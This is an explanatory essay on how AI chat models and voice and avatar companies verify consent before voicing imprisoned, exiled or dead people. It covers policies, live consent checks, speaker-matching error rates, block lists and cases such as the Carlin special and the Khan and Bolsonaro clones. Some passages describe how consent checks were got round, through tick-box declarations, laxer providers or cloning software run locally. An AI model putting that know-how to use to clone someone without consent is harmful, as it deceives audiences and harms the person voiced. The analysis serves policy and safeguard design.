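# How AI systems should verify authorization before voicing an absent or silenced person

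## What it means to speak for someone who cannot answer

AI systems can write in a known person's manner, copy a voice from recordings and animate a face from photographs. People now use them to speak for politicians in prison, for exiles and for the dead. Voicing means producing first-person words, sound or video presented as coming from a real person. This raises the old problem of who may speak for whom, and how anyone else can tell, when nobody can ask the person.

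In an invented example, a volunteer for an opposition party writes to a chat model: "Our leader has been in prison since March and she has agreed to this. Write her speech for Saturday's rally, about five minutes, then read it in her voice." He attaches three old recordings and a one-page letter from her lawyer.

The leader is the absent person, who cannot take part even though the words will appear to be hers. She is absent because she is in prison, but exile, isolation, incapacity or death would have the same effect. The volunteer is the requester, and the lawyer is a representative, someone who claims to act for her, as a relative, a party or an estate might. The volunteer claims to have her authorization, which is permission for a particular use, given by her or by someone entitled to give it for her. He does not claim to have content approval, which is her agreement to the actual words,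 and she can't have given it because the speech does not exist yet. Any wishes she had recorded before her arrest would be a standing instruction. The chain of evidence is the recorded steps by which her permission passed from her cell to the lawyer, the party and the volunteer, and so far the model has only the last link.

### From a draft to a persona

The volunteer could end up with quite different things, the least committal of which is a draft. The model writes a speech, the lawyer takes it into the prison, and the leader changes or rejects it before anyone else hears it. An imitation of her style goes a little further, presenting a speech "as she might have given it", which a reader can take for homage or satire. A first-person statement carries her name, and readers will suppose that she made it. With a voice clone, a synthetic voice built to sound like a particular person, the crowd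 seems to hear her say it. An avatar, which usually comes with a voice clone, adds a synthetic moving image of her speaking. A persona that answers questions goes furthest, because supporters could ask their leader about pensions and get a reply that nobody had written beforehand.

Morris and Brubaker's *Generative Ghosts* (2024) calls an agent that mimics a living person and acts for them a generative clone, and one that represents a dead person a generative ghost. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm use the broader term digital duplicates, which *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), a paper on Holocaust testimony, quotes as "partial, at least semi-autonomous, digital recreations of real people". The semi-autonomous part matters most for consent, because the leader could read and approve a five-minute speech but not answers to questions that no one has asked yet. Shi and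 DiFranzo's *Beloved Afterlives* (2026) examined the public pages of 93 memorial, persona and voice products and similarly found that anyone can trace a recorded answer back to the speaker, while an open-ended persona may make plausible first-person claims with no visible message or interview behind them.

The sociologist Erving Goffman divided the speaker into three roles, which Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) summarise in *The Fabricated Front*: the animator produces an utterance, the author composes it, and the principal is the one whose position it establishes. A press secretary animates words that speechwriters composed on behalf of an office, and the podium and seal make this clear to the audience. In the volunteer's request, the software would be both author and animator, and the leader would remain the principal. That is not wrong in itself, since plenty of politicians don't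 write their own speeches. But a crowd that hears the leader's own voice has no such sign that someone else is speaking for her, and it will hold her to the position regardless of who wrote the words.

Britain once came close to testing whether the voice matters when the words are exact. From October 1988 to September 1994, the government barred broadcasters from airing the voices, though not the words, of representatives of Sinn Féin and ten other republican and loyalist groups in Northern Ireland. Journalists could still interview Gerry Adams, Sinn Féin's president, but young actors from Belfast's drama schools spoke his words, according to *Jean Seaton interviewed for BBC's 'Being Gerry Adams'*, from CAMRI, the University of Westminster's media research institute. Within days of the ban, the Home Office had told the BBC that it could show film of the speaker with a voice-over account of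 the words, according to a confidential government paper in the Northern Irish public records (PRONI, 1993).

In 1993 Adams gave an interview in which observers found him "nervous, defensive and unconvincing". According to the Irish news site The Journal, the BBC's head of news, Tony Hall, believed that the actor's steady delivery had kept viewers from judging this for themselves. That is one editor's opinion of one interview, but it shows what a voice can add to accurate words. A voice clone would go further than the actor did, because listeners would hear a frightened or exhausted prisoner sounding confident, apparently in her own voice.

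The order from draft to persona describes what each form suggests, but people do not always interpret the forms that way. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) compared chatbots that spoke as a dead person with chatbots that described the person in the third person. Some participants treated the third-person chatbots as though the dead person were talking.

### Four questions in one sentence

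A checker who is told "She has agreed" needs to answer four separate questions: is the volunteer who he says he is, did the leader agree, did she agree to these words, and is the use lawful?

Suppose the volunteer and the lawyer's letter are both genuine, but the letter confirms only that the lawyer represents the leader. The leader refused when the lawyer asked, and the campaign office went ahead anyway. Suppose instead that she did agree to a cloned speech and the newspapers reported it, but the user is an impostor who works for the governing party and wants a version in which she admits to taking bribes. An identity check would stop the impostor but approve the genuine volunteer, even though the leader had refused.

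A person's agreement to be voiced is separate from her agreement to the words, and either can easily exist without the other. She may have agreed to a speech urging people to vote, while the model's draft calls for a general strike. Or she may have written every line herself, in a letter to her sister, but never agreed to have a machine read it to a crowd.

In early 2025 the Albanian actor Anila Bisha agreed to lend her face and voice to Diella, a virtual assistant for a government services portal. She stood talking for hours so that the avatar's mouth would move properly, according to Citizen Digital's *The woman fighting to reclaim her face from Albania's 'AI minister'*. That September the prime minister, Edi Rama, made the chatbot minister of public procurement. Bisha found out while watching the live presentation of the new cabinet. "I did not understand the consequences that would follow,"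 she told the German broadcaster DW. She had consented, but only to the use of her face and voice for a help desk. Unlike someone who cannot answer, she has been able to object in public.

Lawfulness is a separate question. Some places have a right of publicity, a legal right to control commercial or other listed uses of one's name, voice or likeness. Where this right covers only advertisements, the volunteer might break no law by cloning the voice of a woman who had refused. And if a court had forbidden her to address the public, her consent would not settle whether the clone was lawful. *Brazil banned Bolsonaro from speaking. His AI avatar spoke anyway* (The Next Web, 2026) describes a similar dispute over Jair Bolsonaro's openly labelled avatar.

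A label saying "AI-generated" answers none of the four questions. In October 2026, an avatar of Erion Veliaj, the mayor of Tirana, addressed residents from his official Instagram account. Veliaj has been in custody since February 2025 on corruption charges that he denies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Tirana mayor Erion Veliaj uses AI avatar to address voters from jail* that the four-minute video carried an AI label, and that the avatar said he had no other way to send the greeting and promised free school lunches. Viewers could learn from the label that software made the pictures, and from the account that someone with access to it had posted them. Neither shows whether Veliaj read the promise before it was posted, which matters because he is still officially the mayor.

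### Who can check what

Several hands may touch the volunteer's speech before Saturday, and each can find out different things.

The chat model can check only the conversation and the uploaded files. It can detect that the lawyer's letter is dated before the arrest, or that the lawyer mentions a written statement but not the use of the leader's voice. It cannot tell a real letterhead from a good copy or call the number printed on it. If the volunteer adds that he is the leader's cousin, the model cannot verify that either.

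A voice or avatar company can do more to check the requester. It has the requester's account and usually a payment, and it can ask for identity papers. It can also run a live consent check, in which the person to be voiced must pass a test in real time, such as reading a random phrase aloud. This check is useful when that person can get to a microphone, but the leader can't.

Many products seem to ask for much less. Of the 93 that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 53 relied on the uploader's assertion, 14 were built around people recording or creating their own representation, 11 described identity verification, and three relied on a contract with an enterprise customer. The other 12 left the matter unclear. One person did most of the coding, using public pages, so the study could have missed strict checks that companies didn't document. Also, 17 of the 93 products are for dead pets, where no consent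 check would be expected. Even allowing for these limits, relying on the uploader's word looks like the usual practice.

The publisher, meaning whoever plays the speech at the rally, posts it or broadcasts it, is best placed to learn about the leader herself. An editor can telephone the lawyer, on a number the editor looked up independently, and ask when the lawyer last saw her and what exactly she said. The publisher also has the final version, so it is the one who can ask whether she approved the words people will hear. The model worked from a draft, the voice company received a script, and the volunteer may have rewritten the text in between.

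Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and media organisations, similarly divides responsibility among the builders, creators and distributors of synthetic media. Its *How the risk of synthetic media that affects global election information* (2024) applies this division to a fake phone call from President Biden, which a detection company traced to ElevenLabs' voice technology. The analysis suggests that human moderators at ElevenLabs might have caught the call before it went out. That may be true in Biden's case, because a moderator would only need to recognise his voice and guess that he was not the customer. But a moderator who recognised the jailed leader's voice still would not know whether she had agreed.

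Each checker may also rely on the one before. The broadcaster assumes that the voice company verified consent, the voice company relies on a box the volunteer ticked, and the volunteer relied on a letter that no one has authenticated.

### Two ways of getting it wrong

When a system makes a false acceptance, it puts words in someone's mouth, and how much that matters depends on whether the person can answer back. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters heard a fake Biden tell them not to vote in the primary, and the president's staff publicly denied it was him. Michal Šimečka, the leader of Progressive Slovakia, had more difficulty responding to a fake recording in which he seemed to discuss buying votes. It came out during the 48-hour silence before Slovakia's 2023 election, when his party could do no formal campaigning. Partnership on AI considers it unclear whether the recording affected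 the result. The imprisoned leader's silence has no fixed end. A fake statement from her would also be harder to rebut, because it would come from her own side with a lawyer's letter attached.

*Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) treats this kind of harm as a loss of representational autonomy, roughly a person's control over how others see and hear them, and notes that harm is difficult to prove under existing law. Complaining is also difficult. Of the 93 products Shi and DiFranzo audited, 52 offered a generic report process and 11 offered a clearer route for impersonation or takedown, but a prisoner without internet access can use neither.

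The mistake can also harm other people. *A Dead Man's AI Doppelgänger Spoke in Court* (Prada, 2026) reports that Arizona judges ruled that using an AI video of a dead victim at a sentencing was fundamentally unfair to the defendant. Clones can also make people doubt the real voice. According to *China's AI voice clone debate* (Metteo, 2026), the well-known Chinese voice actor Shen Anyu complains that copies of his voice have become so common that some platforms mistake his real voice for AI. A leader who smuggled out a genuine recording might meet the same disbelief.

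A false refusal happens when she did agree, but the model or the company turns the volunteer away. This harms her and the people who wanted to hear her, and it benefits whoever locked her up. Hardly anyone will notice the error, because a speech that was never made leaves nothing to report. A fake speech may make the news, so a company that learns only from its scandals will drift towards refusing.

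The free-expression argument carries weight here. In *Generative artificial intelligence for human rights*, Yavuz and Vermeulen object that public debate treats deepfakes only as a threat and neglects their good uses. They cite the prison speeches of Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, one of which drew over 4.5 million views despite official attempts at censorship, as McKay reports in *Former Pakistan PM Imran Khan Uses AI Voice Clone*. They also cite the Unfinished Votes project, in which a deepfake of Joaquin Oliver, a 17-year-old killed in a US school shooting, asks people to vote in his place for strict gun laws. They regard the technology as dual-use and want regulation that places proportionate limits on misuse. Their argument can be extended, because a government that holds someone without contact also destroys the evidence of what that person wants. If AI systems could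 voice only people who give live consent, that government could decide which prisoners are heard.

FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, also argues that existing deepfake laws would probably fail strict scrutiny, the demanding test that US courts apply to many restrictions on speech, and that fraud and defamation law handles the real harms better. That argument limits what legislatures may do, but a voice company can still decline a customer without violating the constitution. If every company with a good product declines, though, the effect on the prisoner is much the same as a legal ban.

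The legal scholars Dimitrios Kagiaros and Mathilde Pavis go further and ask whether free expression might include a right to deepfake people with or without their consent, which Kagiaros discusses in The Last Human Voice Podcast's *The Right to Deepfake, with Dr Dimitrios Kagiaros*. The clone carries the leader's speech only if she agreed to it; otherwise the speech is the volunteer's. The volunteer's speech may still deserve protection, as satire does, but it adds nothing to her freedom. The case for voicing silenced people therefore depends on the authorization being real. That case also makes a wrong refusal more serious and gives a checker a reason to look harder for evidence before turning the volunteer away.

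How much harm a wrong refusal does also depends on the form. The British ban kept Adams's voice off the air, but broadcasters could still air his words. If the voice company turns the volunteer down, a colleague can still read the leader's letter from the stage and tell the crowd whose letter it is. If the chat model refuses to help draft something for the leader to correct, she loses more, and the refusal protects her from very little, because nothing would have gone out until she had seen it.

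## Deciding whether a request needs permission

Before asking anyone for a lawyer's letter, a checker should find out whether the request needs permission. The leader does not have to authorize a draft that she will read and correct herself, because she gives or withholds her agreement by correcting it. Many other requests about her need no permission either. A student can ask a model how she would probably defend her tax plan, a novelist can put her in a story, and a columnist who despises her can ask for a spoof of her speeches.

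### Whose statement will people think it is?

A request needs authorization when the audience will take the result as a new statement by the absent person. Quotation doesn't need it because nothing in a quotation is new. A model that reproduces the leader's 2019 budget speech, with the date attached, must quote it accurately but doesn't need her permission (copyright is a separate question). The exemption is weaker when a voice clone reads the quotation aloud. If she told dockworkers in 2019 to stay out until they won, and her party plays that line in her cloned voice during a strike in 2026, the dockworkers will take it as a new instruction.

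History lessons, fiction and criticism give someone else's view of the absent or silenced person, and the audience usually knows it. Satire is harder to judge because it is written as if that person were speaking, sometimes in an imitation of their voice, and it works only if the audience recognizes it as satire. Many likeness laws make exceptions for satire and news, but listeners can still mistake legal satire for the person's own words.

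A good reason not to require permission for any of these is that the people in power would refuse it. An interior minister could block satire about himself if comedians needed his consent. If historians needed the consent of heirs, the children of dictators could control what textbooks say about their parents.

The exemption for drafts depends on a later step that the model can't see. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has a similar exemption in another field. It requires a qualified person to review high-risk legal or medical recommendations before anyone receives them as advice, but exempts internal drafting. Even if the volunteer is honest, his request doesn't fit that pattern, because he wants the speech and the finished recording together, in time for Saturday. A lawyer can bring two typed pages back from a prison with corrections marked on them, but no one can mark up a finished recording that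 way.

A checker should sort requests by what they will produce and who will receive it, and give less weight to how the requester describes them. "It's for a novel" is plausible for a chapter in which a jailed leader argues with her cellmate, but much less plausible for a five-minute speech that gives the date and location of a real rally.

### What the developers' rules demand

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar the use of someone's likeness or voice "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity". A realistic clone is therefore acceptable if the person consents, and consent isn't needed for a spoof that nobody could mistake for the real person. OpenAI names no document, recording or identity check that would establish consent. It also doesn't specify whether an heir's permission would be enough when the person is dead and can't consent.

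OpenAI also bars political campaigning and makes no exception for people who have agreed to take part, so the volunteer probably couldn't use its tools for the rally speech even if the leader had clearly authorized it. OpenAI may grant exceptions to particular partners case by case, but its example is national security and law enforcement work, which is very different from the work of an opposition party with a jailed leader.

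OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, is more general. In October 2026, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that OpenAI had reorganised the document around five values. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the "red-line" principles unchanged. In the *Model Spec* (2025), those principles rule out using the models for manipulation at scale or for "eroding participation in civic processes". They would cover a flood of fake speeches telling the leader's supporters to stay at home, but they don't help to decide whether she agreed to one speech.

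A passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new version comes closer, although it concerns users rather than third parties. The model may help a user think about what they would want on reflection, but it should not treat its own prediction as "a decision the user has already made". A model that has read all the leader's speeches may predict very well what she would say on Saturday, but it could easily make the same mistake and treat that prediction as something she has already said.

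Anthropic's current impersonation rule depends on falsity and contains no reference to consent. The company bars impersonating real people "to falsely attribute content or mislead audiences about its origin", but exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction". A separate rule on elections covers content that falsely appears to come from a candidate or campaign, including fabricated statements and undisclosed synthetic media. Anthropic names no form of proof in either rule.

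An earlier Anthropic policy barred impersonation "without consent or legal right", which makes the leader's consent seem sufficient. Under the current wording, her consent matters only to the extent that it makes the attribution true, so agreeing to the use of her voice would not cover words she never saw. The current test seems better for absent people, although it is harder to apply.

Anthropic's earlier policy also barred content promoting any candidate or party, but its current election rules don't. An honest campaign speech for the leader therefore seems possible under Anthropic's terms, but probably not under OpenAI's. Anthropic now focuses more on deception. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) adds a section on deceptive campaigns, after state media outlets, government propaganda offices and commercial firms used its model, Claude, to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites.

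Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, describes how Claude should think and behave. Its honesty rules apply to what Claude sincerely asserts. Role-play that a user sets up doesn't count as lying, so Claude can play a dead president for a pupil. Anthropic also expects Claude not to deceive third parties on a user's behalf, as it would by giving a speech meant to fool a crowd. The constitution doesn't specify a document that would settle the volunteer's claim of consent, and leaves that claim to Claude's judgment.

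Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy (December 2024 version) bars impersonating an individual "living or dead" to deceive others without explicit disclosure. Unlike the OpenAI and Anthropic policies, it specifically mentions the dead. Google allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. The rule depends on disclosure rather than consent, so it doesn't require proof of consent.

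In early 2024 ElevenLabs, the voice company whose technology produced the fake Biden call, announced a blunter safeguard called "no-go voices". It was designed to block clones of candidates in presidential and prime ministerial elections, beginning with the United States and Britain. Such a block is much easier to enforce than a consent rule, because the company only has to recognise the voice. But extending the list to the leader's country would block her clone even if she had agreed to it in front of a judge.

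Some companies specify what proof they require. To use YouTube's likeness detection tool, a person must submit a government ID and a short video selfie, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI puts more guardrails on celebrity likenesses after Cranston leads pushback*. This confirms the identity of the person asking YouTube for protection, but not whether the maker of a video had permission. A prisoner would also struggle to supply the selfie.

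### How much evidence to ask for

When a request does need authorization, the checker has to decide how sure to be. Let p be the probability that the authorization is real, H the harm if the system voices the leader without it, and B the good done if she really agreed. Going ahead is better than refusing when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, which rearranges to

p > H / (H + B)

The checker needs to be more than 50% sure if the harm (H) equals the good (B), more than 90% sure if the harm is nine times the good, and more than 99% sure if it is ninety-nine times the good. Nobody can measure H or B for a speech, so the formula is useful mainly for judging whether a fact counts for or against going ahead. Anyone who thinks it wrong to voice a person against her will, even when nobody is fooled or hurt, has to add that wrong to H.

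Realism raises H because more people will believe the result, and because a lifelike imitation can distress a family even when nobody believes it. People have objected to imitations that had nothing to do with elections. In October 2025 OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora, its video app, over what it called "disrespectful depictions" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Zelda Williams, the daughter of the late actor Robin Williams, objected to videos of her father as "not what he'd want".

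Any harm grows with the number of people reached, so a checker should count those who may see a copy as well as the first audience. A nearby election or trial leaves less time for a correction, as with the Slovak recording released during the pre-election silence. Before a trial, the speech may also endanger the absent person herself. If the leader's appeal is on Monday, a prosecutor may quote Saturday's speech against her, and she would have to prove that she never made it.

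A request's connection to elections is a poor reason by itself to ask for proof of authorization. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations concerned elections or voting, while about 0.002% of conversations broke the company's election rules. That is very roughly 250 election conversations for each violation, and not all the violations were impersonation. Asking for proof whenever someone mentioned a candidate would mostly inconvenience people who were doing nothing wrong. It makes more sense to ask when someone wants a statement in the candidate's name.

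When money is at stake, the potential harm is greater because victims could lose it. The checker should also start with a lower p, before looking at any evidence, because the requester has a reason to lie. The harm also depends on what the person is made to say. A false New Year greeting from the leader does little damage, but a false confession to taking bribes could end her career.

H is lower when the person can later correct what was said for her, and a prisoner has little chance to do that. But her isolation also raises B, because a genuine message may be the only one her supporters get. The formula therefore doesn't always require more evidence to speak for a prisoner than for someone else. The amount depends on what the speech is for.

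### The same 200 words, four times

In a hypothetical case, a president who created his country's state pension died ten years ago. Someone asks a model for 200 words in the first person in which he urges the country not to cut the pension. The words are the same in all four uses below.

| | School exercise | Labelled museum exhibit | Party advertisement | Fundraising call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
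| Realism | Typed page | Avatar beside a sign | Voice clone over old footage | Voice clone on a phone line |
| Reach | 30 pupils | Thousands of visitors a month | Millions of voters | 50,000 households, one at a time |
| Nearness to an election | Not relevant | Not relevant | Five days | Five days |
| Money | None | Ticket sales | Indirect | Card numbers taken during the call |
| Harm if false | A weak essay | Visitors misremember his views | Votes won with an endorsement he never gave | The same, plus stolen savings |
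| Who could correct it | The teacher, at once | Historians and family, over months | Family and rival parties, within five days | Hardly anyone else hears it |
| Evidence to ask for | None | Permission from whoever controls his likeness, and sources for his views | Written permission for this campaign and this script, confirmed directly with the person entitled to give it | The same, plus proof of who receives the money |

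The president can't correct any of these himself, so their ranking depends on who else can. The fundraising call ranks above the advertisement, despite reaching fewer people, because rival parties will object to the advertisement by the evening, while a pensioner who hears a familiar voice on the phone has nobody with her to say it's wrong.

A museum doesn't need permission for a printed panel headed "What he might have said", because the panel is a history lesson. An avatar that looks at visitors and says "I" comes closer to needing permission, because visitors will assume that the museum checked the man's views with someone, even if a sign says the avatar is software.

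Permission may not be enough for the two political uses. OpenAI's ban on campaigning would probably exclude both. Anthropic bars mass automated calls to voters that conceal their artificial origin, so the call would have to disclose that it was artificial even if the whole family had signed the script.

Fame is part of the reason that imitating a president is easier to justify in a classroom than in a campaign. A president belongs on the history syllabus, and pupils can compare the invented text with his speeches and votes. If a pupil asked for 200 words in the voice of a classmate who had died last term, the teacher should ring the parents first, even though the same thirty children would read it. In a campaign, the president's fame makes a fake more dangerous. Hours of recordings make the clone convincing, and voters already trust his voice, so a forger gains far more from faking his endorsement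 than an unknown pensioner's.

### The George Carlin special

In January 2024 the podcast *Dudesy*, hosted by the comedian Will Sasso and the writer Chad Kultgen, released *I'm Glad I'm Dead*, an hour of new stand-up in the voice of the American comedian George Carlin, who died in 2008. The hosts presented it as the work of an AI, also called Dudesy, that had studied Carlin's material. At the start, Dudesy told listeners they would hear an impersonation, not Carlin himself, and compared its method to a human impressionist's.

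Carlin's estate, which had given no permission, sued in federal court in California later that month. It claimed that the makers had infringed the copyright in his routines by using them to build the special and violated his right of publicity by using his name and voice. A spokesperson for Sasso then told The New York Times that Dudesy was a fictional character and that Kultgen had written the entire special. The two sides settled in April, so no court ruled on whether the special was lawful. The makers agreed to take it down and not to use Carlin's voice or likeness again without the estate's approval.

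The makers could reasonably argue that the special was their own statement rather than Carlin's. Nobody who heard the opening could think that Carlin had recorded the show, and human impressionists imitate dead comedians without asking their families. Clips could circulate without the opening, but clips of most satire can also lose their context. The special might also have passed Anthropic's current rules as disclosed fiction and OpenAI's as unlikely to confuse anyone.

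Even so, the estate had the stronger argument. The special used an imitation of Carlin to joke about guns, class and streaming services more than to satirize Carlin himself. He had made his living selling hours of stand-up, and the makers were offering another hour under his name. Asking only whether people will be misled is therefore too narrow a test. A requester may also need permission when the product is the person's own kind of performance, even if every listener knows it is an imitation.

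Kultgen, rather than a machine, apparently wrote the jokes. That mattered to the copyright claim, which depended partly on what a machine had done with Carlin's routines. It makes little difference to the publicity claim, which depended on the makers' use of Carlin's name and voice.

The settlement bound only the people who had made that special. OpenAI's Sora let users make a video of a dead comedian by typing a prompt. In 2025 Carlin's family complained again, to OpenAI, alongside the families of Williams and King, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025).

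## How live consent checks work and why absent people fail them

When a request does need authorization, a voice company would ideally get it from the person whose voice it will copy. Several companies now try to do this automatically by asking for a new recording of the speaker, comparing it with the audio the customer uploaded, and refusing to build the clone if the voices don't match. This may take a minute for a podcaster copying her own voice, but the leader in prison can't provide a new recording, and neither can George Carlin, because he is dead.

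### What the speaker has to do

ElevenLabs uses a timed reading for its most realistic voice clones, which it calls professional. After uploading recordings, the customer has ten seconds to read aloud a text that appears on the screen. ElevenLabs compares the voice in this reading with the voice in the recordings and starts building the clone if they match. If they don't, the customer gets four more attempts before having to ask for a manual check. The process is inexpensive for an ordinary customer. In 2024 a reporter at GZERO Media paid $22 for a plan that included a professional clone and uploaded a little over ten minutes of speech.

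A pass is good evidence that somebody who sounds like the person in the recordings was at a microphone that day. It doesn't reveal the speaker's name or show that she knew what the clone was for. She hasn't said that she agrees, because the text she reads is only a test. ElevenLabs infers that she agrees because she took part, which is reasonable when the customer and the speaker are the same person.

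The company also sells instant clones, which need only one to five minutes of audio. According to ElevenLabs' *Clone your voice in every language, in minutes*, customers may clone only their own voice or one they have "verified rights to use", but it requires the voice check for professional clones. The volunteer's three old recordings would probably be long enough for an instant clone.

Microsoft asks the speaker, whom it calls the voice talent, to consent aloud to the use of their speech, in the same language as the training recordings. It also uses this statement to check that the same person speaks in the training recordings, though in *Limited Access* it only "reserves the right" to run speaker recognition on the statement. For a product called personal voice, Microsoft accepts a statement recorded earlier and saved as a file. That is weaker evidence that the speaker is present now,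 but it means a person could complete the check before going to prison.

OpenAI uses a similar procedure for custom voices made from recordings, which it offers only to selected customers. The speaker reads a fixed sentence. In the English version, the speaker claims to own the voice and ends with "I consent to OpenAI using this voice to create a synthetic voice model". OpenAI rejects the recording if the wording differs or if the speaker doesn't match the sample. It supplies the sentence in 16 languages, but not in Turkish, Urdu or Albanian.

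The sentence the speaker reads gives consent to the making of a voice model, but it doesn't specify who will use the model, what it will be used to say or for how long. One recording can also support several attempts to create a voice. Anila Bisha could have read the sentence truthfully for her help-desk avatar, and it would not have shown whether she agreed to the Albanian government later making that avatar a minister.

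D-ID and HeyGen, which make avatars, check the face as well. D-ID requires the speaker to record the consent statement through a webcam rather than upload a file, and to read out a passcode that changes each time. Its software transcribes the statement to check the words and compares the face with the avatar footage, while an outside tool compares the voice. HeyGen (2026) lets customers upload a finished video, but they must still read out a unique code. It then compares facial measurements from the footage with those from a separate verification recording, according to its *Biometric Information Privacy Notice* (2024).

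A face match, a voice match and a new passcode together make impersonation much harder for a stranger. But they prove only that the person on camera is the person in the footage, so that person would pass all three checks even with a guard standing behind the webcam.

OpenAI's Sora used a similar capture for its likeness feature until OpenAI closed the app in 2026. Users recorded their face and voice, then chose who could put them in videos. OpenAI never applied this check to dead historical figures, which is how videos of Martin Luther King Jr. appeared.

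### What Consumer Reports found

Many services have required much less. In March 2025 Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, reviewed six voice-cloning companies: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. Its testers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio. IT Brew (2025) reported that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required testers only to tick a box or make a similar declaration that they had the legal right to clone the voice. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reported that testers could "easily create" clones on four of the products from publicly accessible audio, and a party leader has hours of such recordings.

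Consumer Reports concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of the six companies had failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning. Descript and Resemble AI did somewhat better. Descript made the tester read and record a consent statement, but Consumer Reports judged that a user could easily get around it. Consumer Reports later told a US Senate subcommittee that many of the services neither made users read a consent script nor collected identifying information about them.

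The review used six products and one employee's voice to test whether a check existed. That sample is large enough for this purpose but far too small to measure how often a check makes mistakes.

Speechify used to let developers declare a speaker's consent by sending the speaker's name and email address. It ended this option for every customer on 23 September 2026, according to its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*. The speaker must now read a phrase that works only once and soon expires. Speechify transcribes the recording, rejects it if the words are wrong or the voice belongs to someone else, and keeps it as the consent record. The company gave customers less than its usual 12 months' notice because it considered unchecked cloning a safety liability. Existing clones were unaffected.

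In their 2026 audit, Shi and DiFranzo covered far more products, but they read the companies' public pages and didn't try to make clones. Someone should repeat the 2025 test with enough attempts to estimate error rates. OpenAI, HeyGen, D-ID and Speechify explain their checks to customers but don't give error rates.

### When the software gets the speaker wrong

Speaker matching turns each of two recordings into a list of numbers that reflects how the voice sounds, regardless of the words. Software compares the lists and produces a similarity score. Recordings of the same person tend to score high and recordings of different people low, but the scores overlap. For example, a woman with a cold can sound less like her own earlier recording than her sister does. The company therefore has to choose a threshold and accept every score above it.

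In speaker verification, a false acceptance means the software passes the wrong speaker, and a false rejection means it refuses the right one. Raising the threshold for a match reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections.

Honest users often fail the check for ordinary reasons. In *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice*, ElevenLabs suggests checking that the microphone isn't muted, removing background noise and speaking in the same style as the training audio. Customers who have used up their attempts can try again after 24 hours or ask support staff to look into it.

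In an invented example, a company receives 10,000 requests, 1% of them fraudulent, and its check has a false acceptance rate of 2% and a false rejection rate of 3%. The check accepts 2 of the 100 fraudulent requests and refuses the other 98. It also refuses 297 of the 9,900 honest requests. About three-quarters of the 395 refusals are therefore of honest requests, even though the check is right about 97% of the time.

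If everyone gets five attempts, as at ElevenLabs, and the attempts are independent, almost no honest user fails all five, but about 10 of the 100 frauds get through instead of 2. Real attempts aren't independent, since a bad microphone affects every attempt, so both effects would probably be smaller.

Suppose that 100 of the honest requests come from people like the volunteer, assuming he is telling the truth, or from families whose relative agreed before dying. The check refuses all 100, so the false rejection rate for this group is 100% rather than 3%. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the company has no new recording to score.

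A failed check is also almost no evidence about whether these requests are authorized. Failure is a good reason to suspect an ordinary customer because, at the assumed rates, a fraud fails 98% of the time and an honest user 3%, which makes a fraud about 33 times as likely to fail. When the speaker is in prison, an honest volunteer fails 100% of the time and a fraud still fails 98%. When the leader's check fails, the company learns only that she is absent, which it already knew. It should therefore leave p, the probability that the authorization is real, about where it was.

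If the leader is thought to be unable to reach a microphone but a live consent check passes in her name, either the software has accepted someone else or she is less isolated than people think.

### Lists of protected voices

A block list uses the same matching, but a match leads to a refusal. ElevenLabs started one, called "no-go voices", in 2024. In August 2026 Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) announced an agreement with the company that includes a list of "prohibited voices" belonging to candidates and electoral authorities, according to TSE's *Eleições 2026* (2026). Terra's *Eleições 2026* (2026) reported that the plan also includes monitoring attempted fraud and checking audio.

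Long lists produce more false matches, because the software has to compare every upload with every voice on the list. Assume that a comparison with the wrong person gives a match one time in 1,000. With 500 voices on the list, and treating the comparisons as independent, the chance that an innocent upload matches at least one of them is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 0.39

or 39%. A Brazilian general election has thousands of candidates. The company would have to raise the threshold considerably, and it would then miss more of the uploads that really do copy a candidate.

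The list also seems to leave out Jair Bolsonaro, the man Brazilians were arguing about that summer. Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest, had lost his political rights, so he was neither a candidate nor an electoral authority.

Getting onto a list can require the person's presence. Diarra (2026), in *Brazil*, reports that on 26 August the TSE and Google began a campaign for candidates to register with YouTube's likeness tool, which searches for copies of a person's face. The tool requires a government ID and a video selfie, so confinement that stops a prisoner from authorizing a clone also makes it harder to find unauthorized ones.

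### How was a confined man cloned?

If voice companies require a live check, the clones of Imran Khan and Bolsonaro shouldn't exist. Khan was in prison when his party first used his synthetic voice, and AFP reported at the time that the party had used an ElevenLabs tool. Bolsonaro's avatar appeared at his son's campaign launch in July 2026, while he was confined to his home.

José Jance Marques, a lawyer who researches AI at the University of Brasília, concluded that nobody could have made the video without Bolsonaro's participation. He argued that the platforms require the subject to read out phrases and codes during a live verification, Souza (2026) reports in *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE*. Bolsonaro's lawyers told Brazil's Supreme Court that he had not authorized anything and could not have, because court orders had suspended his visits since 17 July.

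Marques's argument depends on the overly strong assumption that every suitable tool has a live check. He named HeyGen and ElevenLabs as the two main platforms, but Consumer Reports had cloned a voice at ElevenLabs the year before by ticking a box. ElevenLabs may have become stricter since then, but a maker could still have used a laxer company or run cloning software on their own computer, where no company sees the request. Khan's party may not have needed either option. Its clone dates from 2023, and if ElevenLabs required no more then than in the 2025 test, ticking a box would have been enough.

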